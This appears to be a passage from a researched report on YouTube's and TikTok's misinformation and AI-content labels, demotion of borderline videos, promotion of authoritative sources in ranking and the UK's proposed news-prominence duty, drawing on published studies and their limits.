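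YouTube had no suitable panel for many of the unlabelled videos. Of the panels in the sample, 96% were on COVID-19, its vaccines or climate change. But an analyst reviewed 100 unlabelled videos and found that 26 dealt with a subject for which a panel already existed. If the same proportion held for all 590 unlabelled videos, YouTube's matching system would have labelled 350 videos and missed about 150 that it had a panel for, a failure rate of around 30%. This estimate is rough because the 100 videos were all in English or French and each covered a single subject.

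The panels and labels that YouTube shows also depend on language. In *Youtube’s safety*, a report for AI Forensics, Jurg, Romano and colleagues checked 12 topic panels and four channel labels in all 83 of YouTube's interface languages in April 2025. Only English had all 16. Spanish, French and German lacked one, a label for fact-checking organisations, while many African and Southeast Asian languages had far fewer. Changing the language setting usually made more difference than changing location, although panels on abortion appeared only inside the United States. According to AI Forensics, YouTube said in meetings that the gaps were unintended and that it had no systematic way to check for them across Europe (Euronews, 2025). AI Forensics also said that YouTube had agreed to address the differences.

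Some viewers misunderstand the panels they see. Hughes, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Viblio*, interviewed 12 YouTube users while they searched for videos and judged how much to trust them. One said he usually ignored the panels because he thought they were advertisements. Another saw a panel linking to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) under a video about COVID-19 vaccines and trusted the video more because she concluded that its information came from the CDC. Twelve interviews can't show how common this mistake is, but it could do real harm if the video is false.

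The panels may nevertheless reduce viewing. In February 2019, YouTube began adding information to many videos about vaccination. *The Effects of an Informational Intervention on Attention to Anti-Vaccination Content* (Kim, Yalcin and colleagues, 2020) compared traffic to these videos with traffic to matched videos without the added information. Traffic to the affected videos fell, both overall and relative to the matched set. However, YouTube was also changing its recommendations in 2019. If those changes reduced traffic to anti-vaccine videos more than to the comparison videos, they could account for some or all of the drop. Traffic figures also do not measure whether the people who kept watching believed the videos any less.

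YouTube could clear up part of this uncertainty by publishing how often people click on its panels. It reported showing the panels more than four billion times in the European Union in the first half of 2023. Science Feedback points out that the EU's code of practice on disinformation also asks for click rates, which YouTube had not provided.

### TikTok's COVID-19 labels

During the pandemic, TikTok attached banners such as "Learn the facts about COVID-19" to videos. For *Learn the Facts About COVID-19*, Ling, Gummadi and Zannettou (2022) collected about 41,000 videos in May 2021 by searching for 26 related hashtags. About 46% had a warning label, nearly always one about COVID-19 or its vaccines. TikTok seemed to assign the labels by hashtag, as they appeared on 99% of videos with #coronavirus but only 10% of those with #mask.

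Creators often add popular hashtags that have nothing to do with a video. In a random sample, Ling and colleagues found 143 English-language videos that weren't about COVID-19 at all, and 33 of them (23%) carried a COVID-19 label anyway. They then examined the 222 that were about it and judged which ones deserved a warning because they contained misinformation or other harmful material. The published counts produce this table:

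| | Had a COVID-19 label | Had no COVID-19 label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved a warning | 20 | 17 | 37 |
| Did not deserve one | 83 | 102 | 185 |

The paper reports 37.3% false positives and 7.7% false negatives, but both are percentages of all 222 videos, which makes the labelling look more accurate than it was. TikTok labelled 54% of the videos that deserved a warning and 45% of those that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the labelled videos, 81% contained nothing harmful, so a viewer who treated the label as a sign of misinformation would usually have been wrong.

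TikTok could reply that the banner was an invitation to learn the facts, not an accusation. Such an invitation is harmless on a video by the World Health Organization (WHO), which did get one, and it may be useful to anyone interested in the subject. On that view, the labels on unrelated videos are still errors, but most of the 83 are not. The 17 omissions are harder to defend. The videos left without a label included a clip of a woman having violent spasms, with a caption about taking the vaccine, and a video claiming that a burnt orange with brown sugar cures COVID-19.

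It is hard to judge the effect of the labels from engagement with the labelled videos, because a video's subject, its age or its creator's popularity could easily produce large differences in likes. The median video without a label had 24,800 likes, compared with 4,900 for the median labelled video. Likes also varied widely by type of label, with a median of 194,000 for videos with the general COVID-19 label and 559 for those with the vaccine label.

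### Publisher and health-source labels

YouTube's publisher label gives a fact about the channel and leaves viewers to decide what it means. The label under a video from the Russian state broadcaster RT, for example, read "RT is funded in whole or in part by the Russian government" and linked to RT's Wikipedia page. YouTube introduced these labels in the United States on 2 February 2018. They were controversial because they covered editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, as well as propaganda outlets.

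Jurg and colleagues found that YouTube's funding labels were missing in several languages, including Danish, Greek, Finnish and Portuguese. The label showing that the Indian government owns the broadcaster Doordarshan appeared for viewers using American English but not for those using Indian English. An earlier ProPublica investigation, carried by NM Political Report, found that some channels belonging to labelled organisations had no label. These included four sports and entertainment channels of China Central Television and a handful of Russian-owned talk shows and cultural programmes, some of which discussed news and history. YouTube would not explain how it decided what counted as a news publisher.

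*State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation* (Nassetta and Gross, 2020) reports two online experiments on YouTube's label, with 580 Americans in April 2020 and 1,275 in July. Participants watched either a video about birdwatching or an RT video that dismissed reports of Russian interference in American elections. The RT video had either no label, the label underneath, or the label's text shown for ten seconds before and after it.

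| RT video | Noticed a label, April | Knew RT was state-funded, April | Noticed a label, July | Knew RT was state-funded, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own label | 38% | 36% | 51% | 51% |
| Label inside the video | 75% | about 48% | 71% | 64% |

In April, YouTube's label was a light grey box, and people who saw it were no more likely to know about RT's funding than people who saw no label. By July, YouTube had changed the box to blue, and the label raised the share of people who knew about the funding by 10 percentage points. The colour may well explain the improvement, but the two experiments also used different participants and videos. There is stronger evidence that labels work better inside the video, because this advantage appeared in both experiments and participants were randomly assigned.

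The July video accused mainstream news organisations of inventing the Russian threat. Without a label, it reduced trust in outlets such as CNN and NBC by about 5% compared with the birdwatching video. With the label inside the video, trust was indistinguishable from that of the birdwatching group. With YouTube's own label, trust was still lower than in the birdwatching group, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08). This is weak evidence that YouTube's label helped, because a drop can lose significance without becoming much smaller.

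As a side effect, people who saw YouTube's version of the label said they would be less trusting of news from social media and from outlets they didn't often encounter. This caution is useful when the unfamiliar outlet is RT, but it could also hurt a small, accurate local newspaper.

These experiments measured answers given immediately after one video. Bradshaw, Elswah and Perini (2023), in *Look Who's Watching*, studied how the public reacted when the labels first appeared. They classified 8,071 comments as supportive, critical or neutral, using 88 widely discussed videos that five state-funded channels had uploaded within three days of the launch. Likes fell for RT but didn't change for the other four channels, which included Al Jazeera English and Voice of America.

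After the labels launched, comments on RT's videos unexpectedly became 30% less likely to be critical, and criticism of RT itself became 70% less likely. Perhaps sceptical viewers left once they saw who funded the channel, or felt that the label made their criticism unnecessary. RT's supporters may also have come to its defence. The comparison covered six days' videos, so a change in the news could also explain the result. The labels were also visible only in the United States, while people anywhere could comment.

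When Betzer and colleagues (2025) studied state-media tags, they knew of only two published studies on how tags affect the perceived accuracy of social media posts. Both found that tags tended to reduce belief in false content, but only one, by Nassetta and Gross, was about YouTube.

Health-source labels, by contrast, give viewers a reason to trust a channel. They identify licensed doctors and national health authorities, such as the UK Health Security Agency. They were the only two of the 16 features that Jurg and colleagues found in every language. They could help a viewer tell a real doctor from an actor in a white coat, if the viewer knows to look for the label. But a licence is evidence about the person and doesn't guarantee that a particular video is right.

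The interviews by Hughes and colleagues suggest that some people will mistake a label about a channel for approval of its content. One participant said she trusted a channel because YouTube had verified it, so she knew it was not "providing false information". YouTube does not check what a channel says when verifying it. A doctor's label at least concerns relevant expertise, but it does not mean that anyone has approved the content either.

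### Fact-checks and "unverified" notices

Fact-check panels come closest to contradicting a claim directly. Godinez and Mustafaraj got one by searching for the theory that Melania Trump has a body double. A panel can list findings from several organisations. These panels matched particular searches more closely than topic panels did, but they were much rarer. They also depend on the viewer typing something close to the claim, so a viewer who comes across the same theory in the Shorts feed would not trigger one.

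TikTok designed its "unverified" notice for videos that fact-checkers have reviewed without reaching a conclusion. It announced the notice on 3 February 2021 and introduced it first in the United States and Canada (TikTok, 2021). According to Northeastern University's description of TikTok's moderation, the banner at the top of the video reads "Caution: video flagged for unverified content". Viewers who press the share button get a second message asking them to confirm, and must choose between "cancel" and "share anyway". TikTok also notifies the video's creator.

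When TikTok tested a notice on flagged videos, viewers shared them at a 24% lower rate, and likes on them fell by 7%. This is the clearest sign that a notice can change behaviour on a real video feed, but the announcement by Gina Hernandez, a TikTok product manager, does not give the number of viewers, the length of the test or a margin of error.

The test also combined a warning with an extra step. Some people may have reconsidered because they learned that the claim was unverified, while others may have found the second button a nuisance. Likes, which required no extra step, fell much less, which is consistent with the extra step causing a good part of the fall in sharing. But people may also like and share for different reasons, so the comparison is not conclusive.

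9to5Mac reported at the time that TikTok would keep flagged videos out of other users' For You feeds, in addition to showing the notice. TikTok did not report whether people believed the videos less or watched less of them. The prompt would presumably also discourage people from sharing videos that later prove to be true.

Experiments based on text platforms broadly support the finding on sharing. Bradshaw and colleagues cite work in which a "disputed" flag on Facebook-style news posts made people less likely to share a story. Other experiments found a modest reduction in belief. Several later studies failed to reproduce the backfire effect, an older worry that corrections might strengthen a false belief. Where the effect has appeared, it has mostly been in small political subgroups.

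### Notes and citations from viewers

Platforms can also ask viewers to supply context. YouTube began testing viewer-written notes in the United States in June 2024, and TikTok launched a similar feature there, called Footnotes, in July 2025. Both resemble Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's, and the system selects notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. This makes it harder for one political camp to take over the notes, but it may leave the most divisive claims without notes.

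Hughes and colleagues built Viblio, a Chrome extension that lets any viewer attach a source to a passage in a YouTube video. The viewer pastes in a link, sets the start and end times, and marks the source as supporting the claim, refuting it or providing further explanation. Other viewers see the citation in a panel below the video while that passage plays, in green for support, red for refutation and blue for explanation. They can also browse all the citations as a list.

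This design responds to problems from the interviews. A Viblio citation covers a few seconds of speech, whereas YouTube's topic panels cover a whole subject. The colour makes it harder to mistake a source that contradicts the video for one that endorses it. Interviewees disagreed about what a large number of citations would mean. One thought it could show that a creator had done the research, while another said it might be a warning that much of the video was in dispute.

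A second group of 12 people used Viblio over about two weeks, although one didn't finish. Each day they watched two or three videos on subjects ranging from the history of cereal to abortion and election fraud. They rated each video's credibility from 1 to 5 beforehand, and again after watching it and looking at the citations. All of them found Viblio easy to use. The citations raised some ratings and lowered others. One participant was wary of a Fox News video at first but gave it a higher score after seeing that the citations supported its facts.

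The Viblio study had no comparison group that watched the videos without citations, so a participant's rating could have changed because of the video itself. Hughes and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. The participants were paid and knew that the study was about credibility, yet nine of the 12 opened no more than five sources each over the whole period. One said he found it hard to read citations while following a video, and that he didn't normally watch YouTube with that much concentration. Viblio worked only on computers, whereas mobile devices accounted for around 90% of YouTube's watch time. The study also assumed that contributors would act in good faith, so it did not test what happens when campaigners add misleading sources.

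On TikTok, health professionals answer misleading videos with videos of their own. When *'Debunk-It-Yourself'* (2024) asked some of them whether a warning label would make these videos unnecessary, only one participant was satisfied with a label, and four had never seen one. Several wanted to explain why a claim was dangerous, which a short notice can't do. One participant said a label would be enough for an obviously ridiculous claim but not for a convincing one that commenters seemed to believe.

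### AI labels

An AI label indicates how someone made a video, but not whether the video is accurate. An AI-generated animation can explain vaccines correctly, and a real person on camera can recommend a useless cure.

Labels for AI content come from three sources. Creators can disclose their use of AI, and *TikTok AI disclosure policy* (Rodrigue, 2026) explains that TikTok requires this for realistic-looking video, images and audio, but not for basic editing. Platforms can also read metadata (information stored in the file), which some AI tools add using the C2PA standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Finally, platforms can try to detect AI material themselves. *AI Labels Everywhere* (Satish M, 2026) reports that in 2026 YouTube began automatically labelling some undisclosed photorealistic AI content and made its labels more visible. In October, YouTube also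 started labelling AI-generated music, according to *YouTube labels AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026).

By November 2026, TikTok had labelled more than a billion videos. It had joined C2PA's steering committee in July, and Gutelle (2026) expected this to spread the use of such labels but not to solve the problem of volume. The transparency rules of the EU's AI Act now apply, but Kuipers (2025) notes in *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* that the act mainly regulates the tools that generate content and does not directly oblige platforms to label it.

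The count of a billion labels does not show how many AI videos TikTok missed. Indicator, an online publication, tested five platforms by posting AI images and videos it had made itself. In October 2025, the platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts. When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new items, YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third. LinkedIn and Pinterest had the highest rate, at 67%.

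The result depended heavily on which tool had made the content. YouTube recognised everything from OpenAI's models in the March test, but both YouTube and TikTok missed some images from Meta AI. IPTC, a body that sets technical standards for news media, points out that Meta records the use of AI in a different metadata field. That kind of failure should be fairly easy to fix. But a person who wants to deceive viewers can use a tool that adds no metadata, and the platform then has to rely on detection.

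Studies of ordinary users' posts find similar gaps. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found that 58% of the AI content collected on TikTok in a first round had no label, and 41% had none in a second. Creators had added all but one of the labels. SIMODS later found visible labels on a smaller proportion of misleading AI-generated posts, possibly because people who set out to mislead are less willing to disclose that they used AI.

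Kuipers examined more than 12,000 videos with AI-related hashtags on TikTok and YouTube Shorts. TikTok left many videos unlabelled that its own rules covered. YouTube Shorts applied labels more often, but frequently to videos that didn't meet its criteria. Except on a few videos about sensitive subjects, most of YouTube's labels were in the expanded description, which viewers have to open. The data are from before YouTube's changes in 2026, so the placement may now be better.

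When viewers see an AI label, its effect depends on the information it gives. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews experiments that compared labels about a post's origin with labels warning that it might mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but origin labels had little effect on people's intention to engage with a post. Warning labels, alone or combined with origin labels, did more to discourage sharing. The experiments used social media posts in general and recorded intentions, so the results may not fully apply to what people do in a video feed.

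Trust in the maker can fall even when the content is sound. The same review describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. *PaperTok* (2026) found a similar reaction to short videos that AI had made from research papers. Of 100 members of the public, 36 said that learning about the AI reduced their trust, 55 said it had no effect and five said it increased it. Among 18 researchers, 12 reported less trust. These figures are self-reported, and there was no comparison group of people who never learned about the AI.

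The loss of trust gives creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI, and the labelling system relies heavily on their disclosures. But there is little sign that labelled videos lose viewers. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok. Kuipers found that labelled TikTok videos had a higher median view count than unlabelled ones. This doesn't mean that labels attract viewers, since popular creators may be more careful to follow the rules. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) cites a study by Li and Yang in which labels helped people recognise AI content but hardly changed their perceptions of it.

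### Why a label can fail

Viewers can't respond to a label they haven't noticed. In a July 2020 experiment, half of the people who were shown YouTube's publisher label did not report noticing it, even though they had been sent to watch a single video. Attention is probably lower in a feed where the next video is one swipe away. Putting the label inside the video can help a great deal, but twenty seconds of text, a minor interruption to a news report, is longer than many TikTok videos. TikTok avoids this problem by showing its prompt only to people who are about to share a video, so the prompt does nothing for those who just watch.

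A label can also be too general to address the claim in the video. Science Feedback doubts that someone watching a conspiracy theory about the "Great Reset" will click through to the WHO's main COVID-19 page. Ling and colleagues argue that people may learn to ignore a banner that appears on nearly every video about a subject. Both arguments are plausible, but neither study measured viewers' reactions, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that fairly general information about vaccines may have reduced viewing. The label that Nassetta and Gross studied didn't address RT's claims either. When people noticed it, it seems to have worked because the source of RT's funding was a good reason for doubt.

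More specific labels tend to appear later. TikTok can add a banner as soon as someone uploads a video with #coronavirus, but checking a new claim takes time. Suppose a video gets a million views and the "unverified" notice appears after 800,000 of them. If viewers share at a steady rate and the notice then cuts sharing by 24%, total shares fall by less than 5%. TikTok can limit the spread by keeping a video out of the For You feed during the check.

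The timing of a label also matters for the individual viewer. Bradshaw and colleagues cite research on news stories, again from text platforms, which found that a "disputed" flag had no effect on belief if people had already seen the false claim, and that flags worked better when people saw them first. This may be another reason why Nassetta and Gross got better results with a label that filled the screen before the video began. YouTube's panel sits below the video, where viewers may not look until they have heard the video's claims.

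Labelling some false stories may make unlabelled ones more believable, because readers may assume that somebody has checked the rest. Pennycook and colleagues found this "implied truth effect" in a 2020 experiment with news headlines. A year earlier, Clayton and colleagues had found no change in belief in unlabelled false headlines, but their warnings made people more doubtful of true ones. Both results come from text, so the size of either effect on video platforms is uncertain.

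The risk should vary with the type of label. YouTube's topic panels appear beside both accurate and false videos, so a viewer who understands how they work has no reason to treat a missing panel as approval. AI labels are more likely to cause this problem because they divide videos into those marked as synthetic and those left unmarked. The more often viewers see labels on synthetic clips, the more reasonable it may seem to assume that an unlabelled clip is real footage. In Indicator's March test, that assumption would have been wrong for about half of the AI items on YouTube and two-thirds of those on TikTok, because they had no label.

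## Putting credibility into the ranking

A platform that has judged a video's credibility can use that judgement in ranking in three ways. It can demote the video or bar it from recommendations. It can add credibility to what the ranking system optimises for, so that credible videos score higher. Or it can label the video, which affects ranking indirectly, because any change in viewers' behaviour will eventually change the predictions used to calculate the score.

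| Route | YouTube | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Demotion or ineligibility | Documented since 2019 for borderline content | Documented: some misinformation is ineligible for the For You feed |
| Credibility as an objective | The company says it raises authoritative sources; its technical papers do not name credibility as an objective | Absent from the simplified formula leaked in 2021 |
| Labels that change the predictions | Labels in use, effect on ranking unpublished | Labels in use, effect on ranking unpublished |

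Only the first route is well documented at both companies. YouTube's promotion of authoritative sources could work through the second, but the company has not explained the mechanism.

### The three routes in the example

In the earlier example, a credible video, A, scored 3.00 and a misleading one, B, scored 3.33. Each route changes a different part of the calculation.

| Change | A's score | B's score | Ranked first |
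|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 3.33 | B |
| A label cuts clicks on B by a fifth | 3.00 | 3.08 | B |
| The platform multiplies B's score by 0.8 | 3.00 | 2.67 | A |
| The platform adds a credibility reward of 1 to A's lift | 3.50 | 3.33 | A |

The label reduces B's chance of a click from 0.20 to 0.16, so its score falls to 0.16 / 0.26 × 5, or about 3.08. A 20% fall in clicks lowers the score by less than 8% because the formula leaves out viewers who skip B and continue down the list. The chance of a click would have to fall by a quarter, to 0.15, for B to tie with A. If the viewers put off by the label left the list instead of continuing, the chance of leaving would rise to 0.14 and B's score would drop to 2.67, below A's.

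Even this may overstate what YouTube's labels can do. Viewers see the topic panel under a video only after clicking on the video, so the panel can't directly reduce clicks from the home page. It could still make viewers less satisfied with the video, which would lower B's lift.

Viewers don't click to choose videos in TikTok's feed, so a label there can't reduce clicks. In the company's test, its "unverified" notice reduced likes by 7%. That would lower the term for likes in the leaked, simplified formula by about 7%, but if likes made up a tenth of a video's score, the total would fall by only 0.7%. The notice reduced sharing much more, but the formula had no term for sharing.

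Demotion is more direct. Multiplying B's score by anything below 0.9 puts A first, whether or not viewers notice anything wrong with B. But a very popular video can still rank first after a fixed reduction. If viewers clicked on B 40% of the time, its score would be 4.00, and multiplying by 0.8 would leave it at 3.20, still ahead of A. Making B ineligible for recommendation avoids this problem, but the penalty is much heavier if the platform has misjudged the video.

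Adding a credibility reward, w, to A's lift gives A a score of 0.5 × (6 + w), which exceeds 3.33 when w is more than 0.67. If YouTube made credibility a secondary objective in its Learned Ranking Function, the system would set w automatically.

Rewarding credibility in the ranking moves credible videos above videos on unrelated subjects, as well as above less credible videos on the same subject. Someone who opened YouTube to watch football might get a lecture on vaccines because the lecture is rated credible and the match has no credibility rating. A platform would therefore have to limit the reward to subjects where accuracy matters, or compare videos only with others on the same subject.

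In this example, the better order, with A first, lowers the expected reward from the list by only about 1.4%, from 1.42 to 1.40. The loss is small because B stays on the list in second place. If the platform removed B and put nothing in its place, the expected reward would be only 0.60, although in practice another candidate would move up.

### How YouTube demotes borderline videos

YouTube announced on 25 January 2019 that it would recommend fewer borderline videos and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. It gave three examples: fake miracle cures for serious illnesses, the claim that the earth is flat, and obvious falsehoods about historical events such as 9/11.

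YouTube's outside evaluators judge, among other things, whether a video promotes inaccurate information or an unsubstantiated conspiracy theory. A classifier trained on their judgements looks for similar videos, and the recommender shows those less often. YouTube has also said that its systems "do not proactively recommend" such content, which could mean that they never recommend it. "Reducing" recommendations suggests instead that the videos are ranked lower, and the company has not published by how much.

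The division of labour matters because evaluators can look up a claim, while the classifier can only learn what rejected videos tend to have in common. It should do well on an old conspiracy theory with a familiar vocabulary, but it may misclassify a new false claim from a calm presenter in a studio as ordinary news. YouTube has not published the classifier's error rates or said which video features it uses.

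In June 2019, YouTube reported that watch time from recommendations of this content had fallen by more than 50%. By December, YouTube had made over 30 changes and put the average fall at 70%. The second figure compares the four weeks from 17 September to 14 October with the time in January when the company first took action. It covers only viewing in the United States that came from recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to.

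That last condition excludes a lot of viewing. In Chen, Nyhan and colleagues' 2020 browsing data, most viewing of alternative and extremist channels came from people who subscribed to channels of the same type. Borderline content is a different category, but if subscribers also account for most of its viewing, a 70% fall in recommended viewing among non-subscribers could leave most of the viewing unchanged. YouTube also did not publish the number of hours before or after, so the size of the fall in hours is unknown.

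### An outside count of conspiracy recommendations

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) carried out the most detailed independent check in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*. Each day from October 2018 to February 2020, their software took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 popular news and information channels and recorded the first 20 videos that YouTube offered to play next. They kept the 1,000 most recommended videos of the day. Over 15 months, they collected more than eight million recommendations.

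To identify conspiratorial videos, the researchers then trained a classifier on about 1,100 examples. It scored each video using its transcript, title and description, up to 200 top comments, and how abusive or incoherent the comments were. When they tested it on 340 other videos, 78% of those it flagged were conspiratorial, and it found 86% of the conspiratorial ones. They adjusted their estimates for false alarms but not for missed videos, so they consider the totals conservative.

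At the end of 2018, almost 10% of the recommendations were conspiratorial. The share began to fall steadily in April 2019, some months after YouTube's announcement, and briefly reached 3% around the start of June. By this simple count, the results are mostly consistent with YouTube's claims.

A second count gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, because more people see them. By this count, the share of conspiracy recommendations peaked at almost 6%, fell until May 2019 and then rose again. By the end of the study, it was only 40% below its level at the time of the announcement. So conspiracy recommendations did not fall by 70% and stay down. This does not directly contradict YouTube's 70% claim, because YouTube measured watch time, used its own definition of borderline content and stopped counting in October 2019.

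Faddoul and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the rebound. Creators may have learned to get round the system, YouTube may have been replacing manual work with a less reliable automated process, or the company may have relaxed its criteria because viewers were unhappy or watching less. The researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

YouTube seems to have demoted some subjects much more effectively than others. The researchers found few recommended videos about the flat earth, miracle cures or 9/11, which were the company's own three examples. They found none promoting conspiracy theories about the new coronavirus, although YouTube hosted many. Videos about secret alien contacts, end-of-the-world prophecies and QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a cabal inside the American government, remained common. The researchers concluded that the choice of what to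 demote depended more on policy than on technology.

The demotion also appeared to work mainly by channel. Before April 2019, ten channels supplied more than 20% of all conspiratorial recommendations, and afterwards they supplied less than 0.5%. Five others rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. These five included the Science Channel and Fox News, which YouTube names as an example of an authoritative news source. Faddoul and colleagues suspect that such channels had a protected status that allowed increasingly borderline videos through.

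Classifier error is a possible, less damning explanation for part of this. Comments accounted for just over half of the classifier's score, and the words it associated with conspiracies included "aliens", "nasa" and "deep" (as in "deep state"). A sober documentary about the search for life on Mars might therefore score highly, as might a routine political report with angry comments below it. The classifier worked fairly well on average in the test on 340 videos, but the test doesn't show whether it worked equally well on every channel.

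The researchers collected recommendations without logging in, so they saw what YouTube suggests to someone whose viewing history it doesn't know. A person who had watched conspiracy videos for years would have been recommended more of them, and nobody outside the company knows whether that person's recommendations improved at the same rate.

### Sharing on other platforms

Demotion leaves the link to a video working, so people can go on posting it elsewhere. In Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, the question was whether they did. The researchers counted links to YouTube videos on Twitter and Reddit over the eight months around the announcement and fitted this model to each type of video:

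ln(v_g,t + 1) = β₁ ln(v_t + 1) + β₂ ln(v_g,t−1 + 1) + β₃T + β₄d

Here v_g,t is the number of videos of type g that people shared on day t, and v_t is the number of all YouTube videos they shared that day. The second term accounts for the previous day's sharing. T is 0 before the announcement and 1 after it, so β₃ measures a sudden change. The variable d is the number of days since the announcement, so β₄ measures a gradual change. The table gives the statistically significant results as approximate percentages.

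| Type of video | Daily trend, Twitter | Daily trend, Reddit | Sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy videos from Faddoul and colleagues' list | −0.8% | −0.6% | None |
| Videos from politically extreme "alternative influence" channels | −0.4% | −0.3% | None |
| All videos from conspiracy-oriented channels | None | None | +16% on Reddit |
| Mainstream news | +0.2% | +0.1% | +10% on Reddit |

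The falls in the first two rows suggest that demotion on YouTube reduces sharing elsewhere. By comparison, sharing of mainstream news, which YouTube had no reason to demote, rose. Buntain and colleagues also cite separate evidence that YouTube had demoted the channels in the second row. In a study from Queensland University of Technology, these channels received 7.8% of recommendations in the first half of February 2019 and 0.4% in the two weeks after the 15th.

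Some of the measured fall in sharing of conspiracy videos could come from the way the list was made. The list consists of videos that YouTube was still recommending often enough for Faddoul and colleagues to collect them. As YouTube's demotion of conspiracy videos took effect, new ones would have been less likely to get onto the list, and links to those missing from it would not have been counted.

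The third row shows that sharing of conspiracy-oriented channels' videos on Reddit rose, although it should have fallen if demotion simply suppressed conspiracy theories. These channels may have started making milder videos that avoided the new limits, and some had deleted or hidden older ones. Buntain and colleagues also raise the more troubling possibility that a demoted video is replaced by a less extreme one from the same channel, because that is the next most suitable recommendation for a fan of conspiracy theories. The viewer would then stay with a channel that also publishes more extreme videos.

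Removal has its own side effects. When YouTube took down "Plandemic", a film full of false claims about COVID-19 and vaccines, in early May 2020, Twitter links to the original stopped almost at once, but for the rest of the month people shared re-uploaded copies on YouTube and a version on BitChute, a video site with little moderation. The film's supporters presented its central figure as a whistleblower, and the removal fitted that story. Buntain and colleagues suggest that demoting the film might have avoided much of this. Demotion might also have left the original available to everyone who already had the link, and a single case can't show whether the film would have reached more people that way or through the copies.

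### Raising authoritative sources

The other half of YouTube's approach is to rank credible sources higher. In 2017 it began giving priority to outlets such as CNN, Fox News, the *Guardian*, India Today and Brazil's Jovem Pan in news searches and the "watch next" panel. YouTube says that by the end of 2019, high-authority channels supplied an average of 93% of the videos in the global top ten results for searches such as "Brexit".

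For health, the aim is to put experts and public health institutions at the top in searches on subjects like vaccines, including long-running subjects as well as breaking news. Google lists news, politics, medicine and science as the areas in which YouTube search gives priority to trusted sources. For music or entertainment, YouTube relies more on relevance, newness and popularity, so that a football fan isn't shown a vaccine lecture.

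Breaking news is especially difficult because a careful video takes longer to make than one that repeats a rumour. In 2019, YouTube responded by showing short previews of written news articles in search results, with a reminder that the facts might change. It also added sections for top and breaking news. These features give credible sources a place on the page without making them compete with other videos on predicted engagement.

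YouTube judges authority mainly by the source. It says it uses signals from Google Search and Google News, including the source's expertise and how relevant and recent the content is, and guidance from outside raters on accuracy. Judging a source takes much less work than checking every video, and the platform can do it before a story breaks. But if an authoritative channel publishes a misleading video and an unknown channel publishes a careful correction, the ranking would favour the misleading video.

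Search is also the easiest place to factor credibility into the ranking, because YouTube can infer that someone who types "MMR vaccine" wants accurate information. On the home page there is no query to infer this from, and YouTube has not published an equivalent of the 93% figure for the home page or Shorts. On its policy page, YouTube mentions authoritative sources in recommendations as well as search, but does not say how often they replace videos the viewer was more likely to watch.

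### The British proposal

The UK government's green paper *Watch this space* (2026) proposes making this kind of promotion a legal duty. Social media companies, and possibly video platforms, would have to make trustworthy news prominent and easy to find. The duty would apply first to news from the public service broadcasters: the BBC, ITV, STV, Channel 4, 5 and the Welsh-language S4C. National and local news publishers might be added later.

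The government's main example is the violence that followed the killing of three girls in Southport in the summer of 2024. False claims spread quickly online, and riots broke out in several parts of the country between 30 July and 7 August. Ofcom, the media regulator, noted that algorithmic recommendations played a pivotal role in spreading divisive and misleading accounts. The government argues in its green paper that making reliable news prominent would help most at such times.

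The proposal also has an economic purpose. Broadcasters are losing viewers and income to online platforms, and Ofcom had already called for urgent steps to secure the survival of public service media in *Public service content should be findable on YouTube* (2025). For broadcasters' programmes in general, the government prefers voluntary deals, such as the one the BBC and YouTube announced in January 2026, and would consider legislation if these fell short. It has a separate plan for news, where it is more inclined towards compulsion. Supporting broadcasters can conflict with correcting misinformation, since a drama may keep a broadcaster solvent without correcting a rumour, and accurate reports from small websites don't help broadcasters.

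YouTube responded by emailing its creators to warn that it might have to promote certain broadcasters over other videos, regardless of what viewers were likely to watch (Sood, 2026, *This proposal has YouTube worried about its recommendation algorithm*). It said creators could then reach fewer people and the home page would feel less personal. Google's *The future of discovery* makes the same case against similar ideas in the European Union, objecting to special treatment for organisations "hand-picked by a government".

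The strength of this objection depends on how platforms would carry out the duty. A rule that put a BBC report at the top of every home page would push other videos down. A separate row of news during a riot or an election would take up some space but leave the rest of the page in its usual order, much like YouTube's existing breaking-news section. The government promises in the green paper to leave platforms flexibility over the method, and it planned research to test several. YouTube is also objecting to something it already does voluntarily in search, where it ranks certain news organisations above other creators. The duty would mainly change who decides when to do this and for whom.

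CCIA (2026), a trade body for technology companies, questions whether there is a problem to solve. It points out that the BBC and ITV reached their agreements with YouTube without any legal requirement. It also argues that the green paper confuses whether people can find public service programmes with whether they choose them over everything else on offer. That distinction works well for entertainment, but less well during a riot, when many people watch what appears in their feed and don't look for another account of events.

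The government has not yet settled what makes a news provider trustworthy. It suggests starting with the definition of a recognised news publisher in the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers broadcasters as well as British organisations that mainly publish news, have editorial control and a standards code, and handle complaints. The material must also come from more than one person, so a lone journalist on YouTube would fail the test, however careful their work. Tax Research UK's *Is politics on YouTube to be censored?* (2026) expresses the fear of many independent commentators that a list of trusted providers would shut out people who challenge mainstream opinion.

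The consultation closed on 31 August 2026 without an immediate decision. On 25 September, *Platforms Will Push Back* (Taylor, 2026) still described compulsion as something the government may choose.

### Experiments with other rankings

No platform has published a trial that ranks videos by credibility and reports the effect on viewing. The closest evidence comes from text feeds, where researchers have tried ranking posts by what people say they want or by how hostile the posts are.

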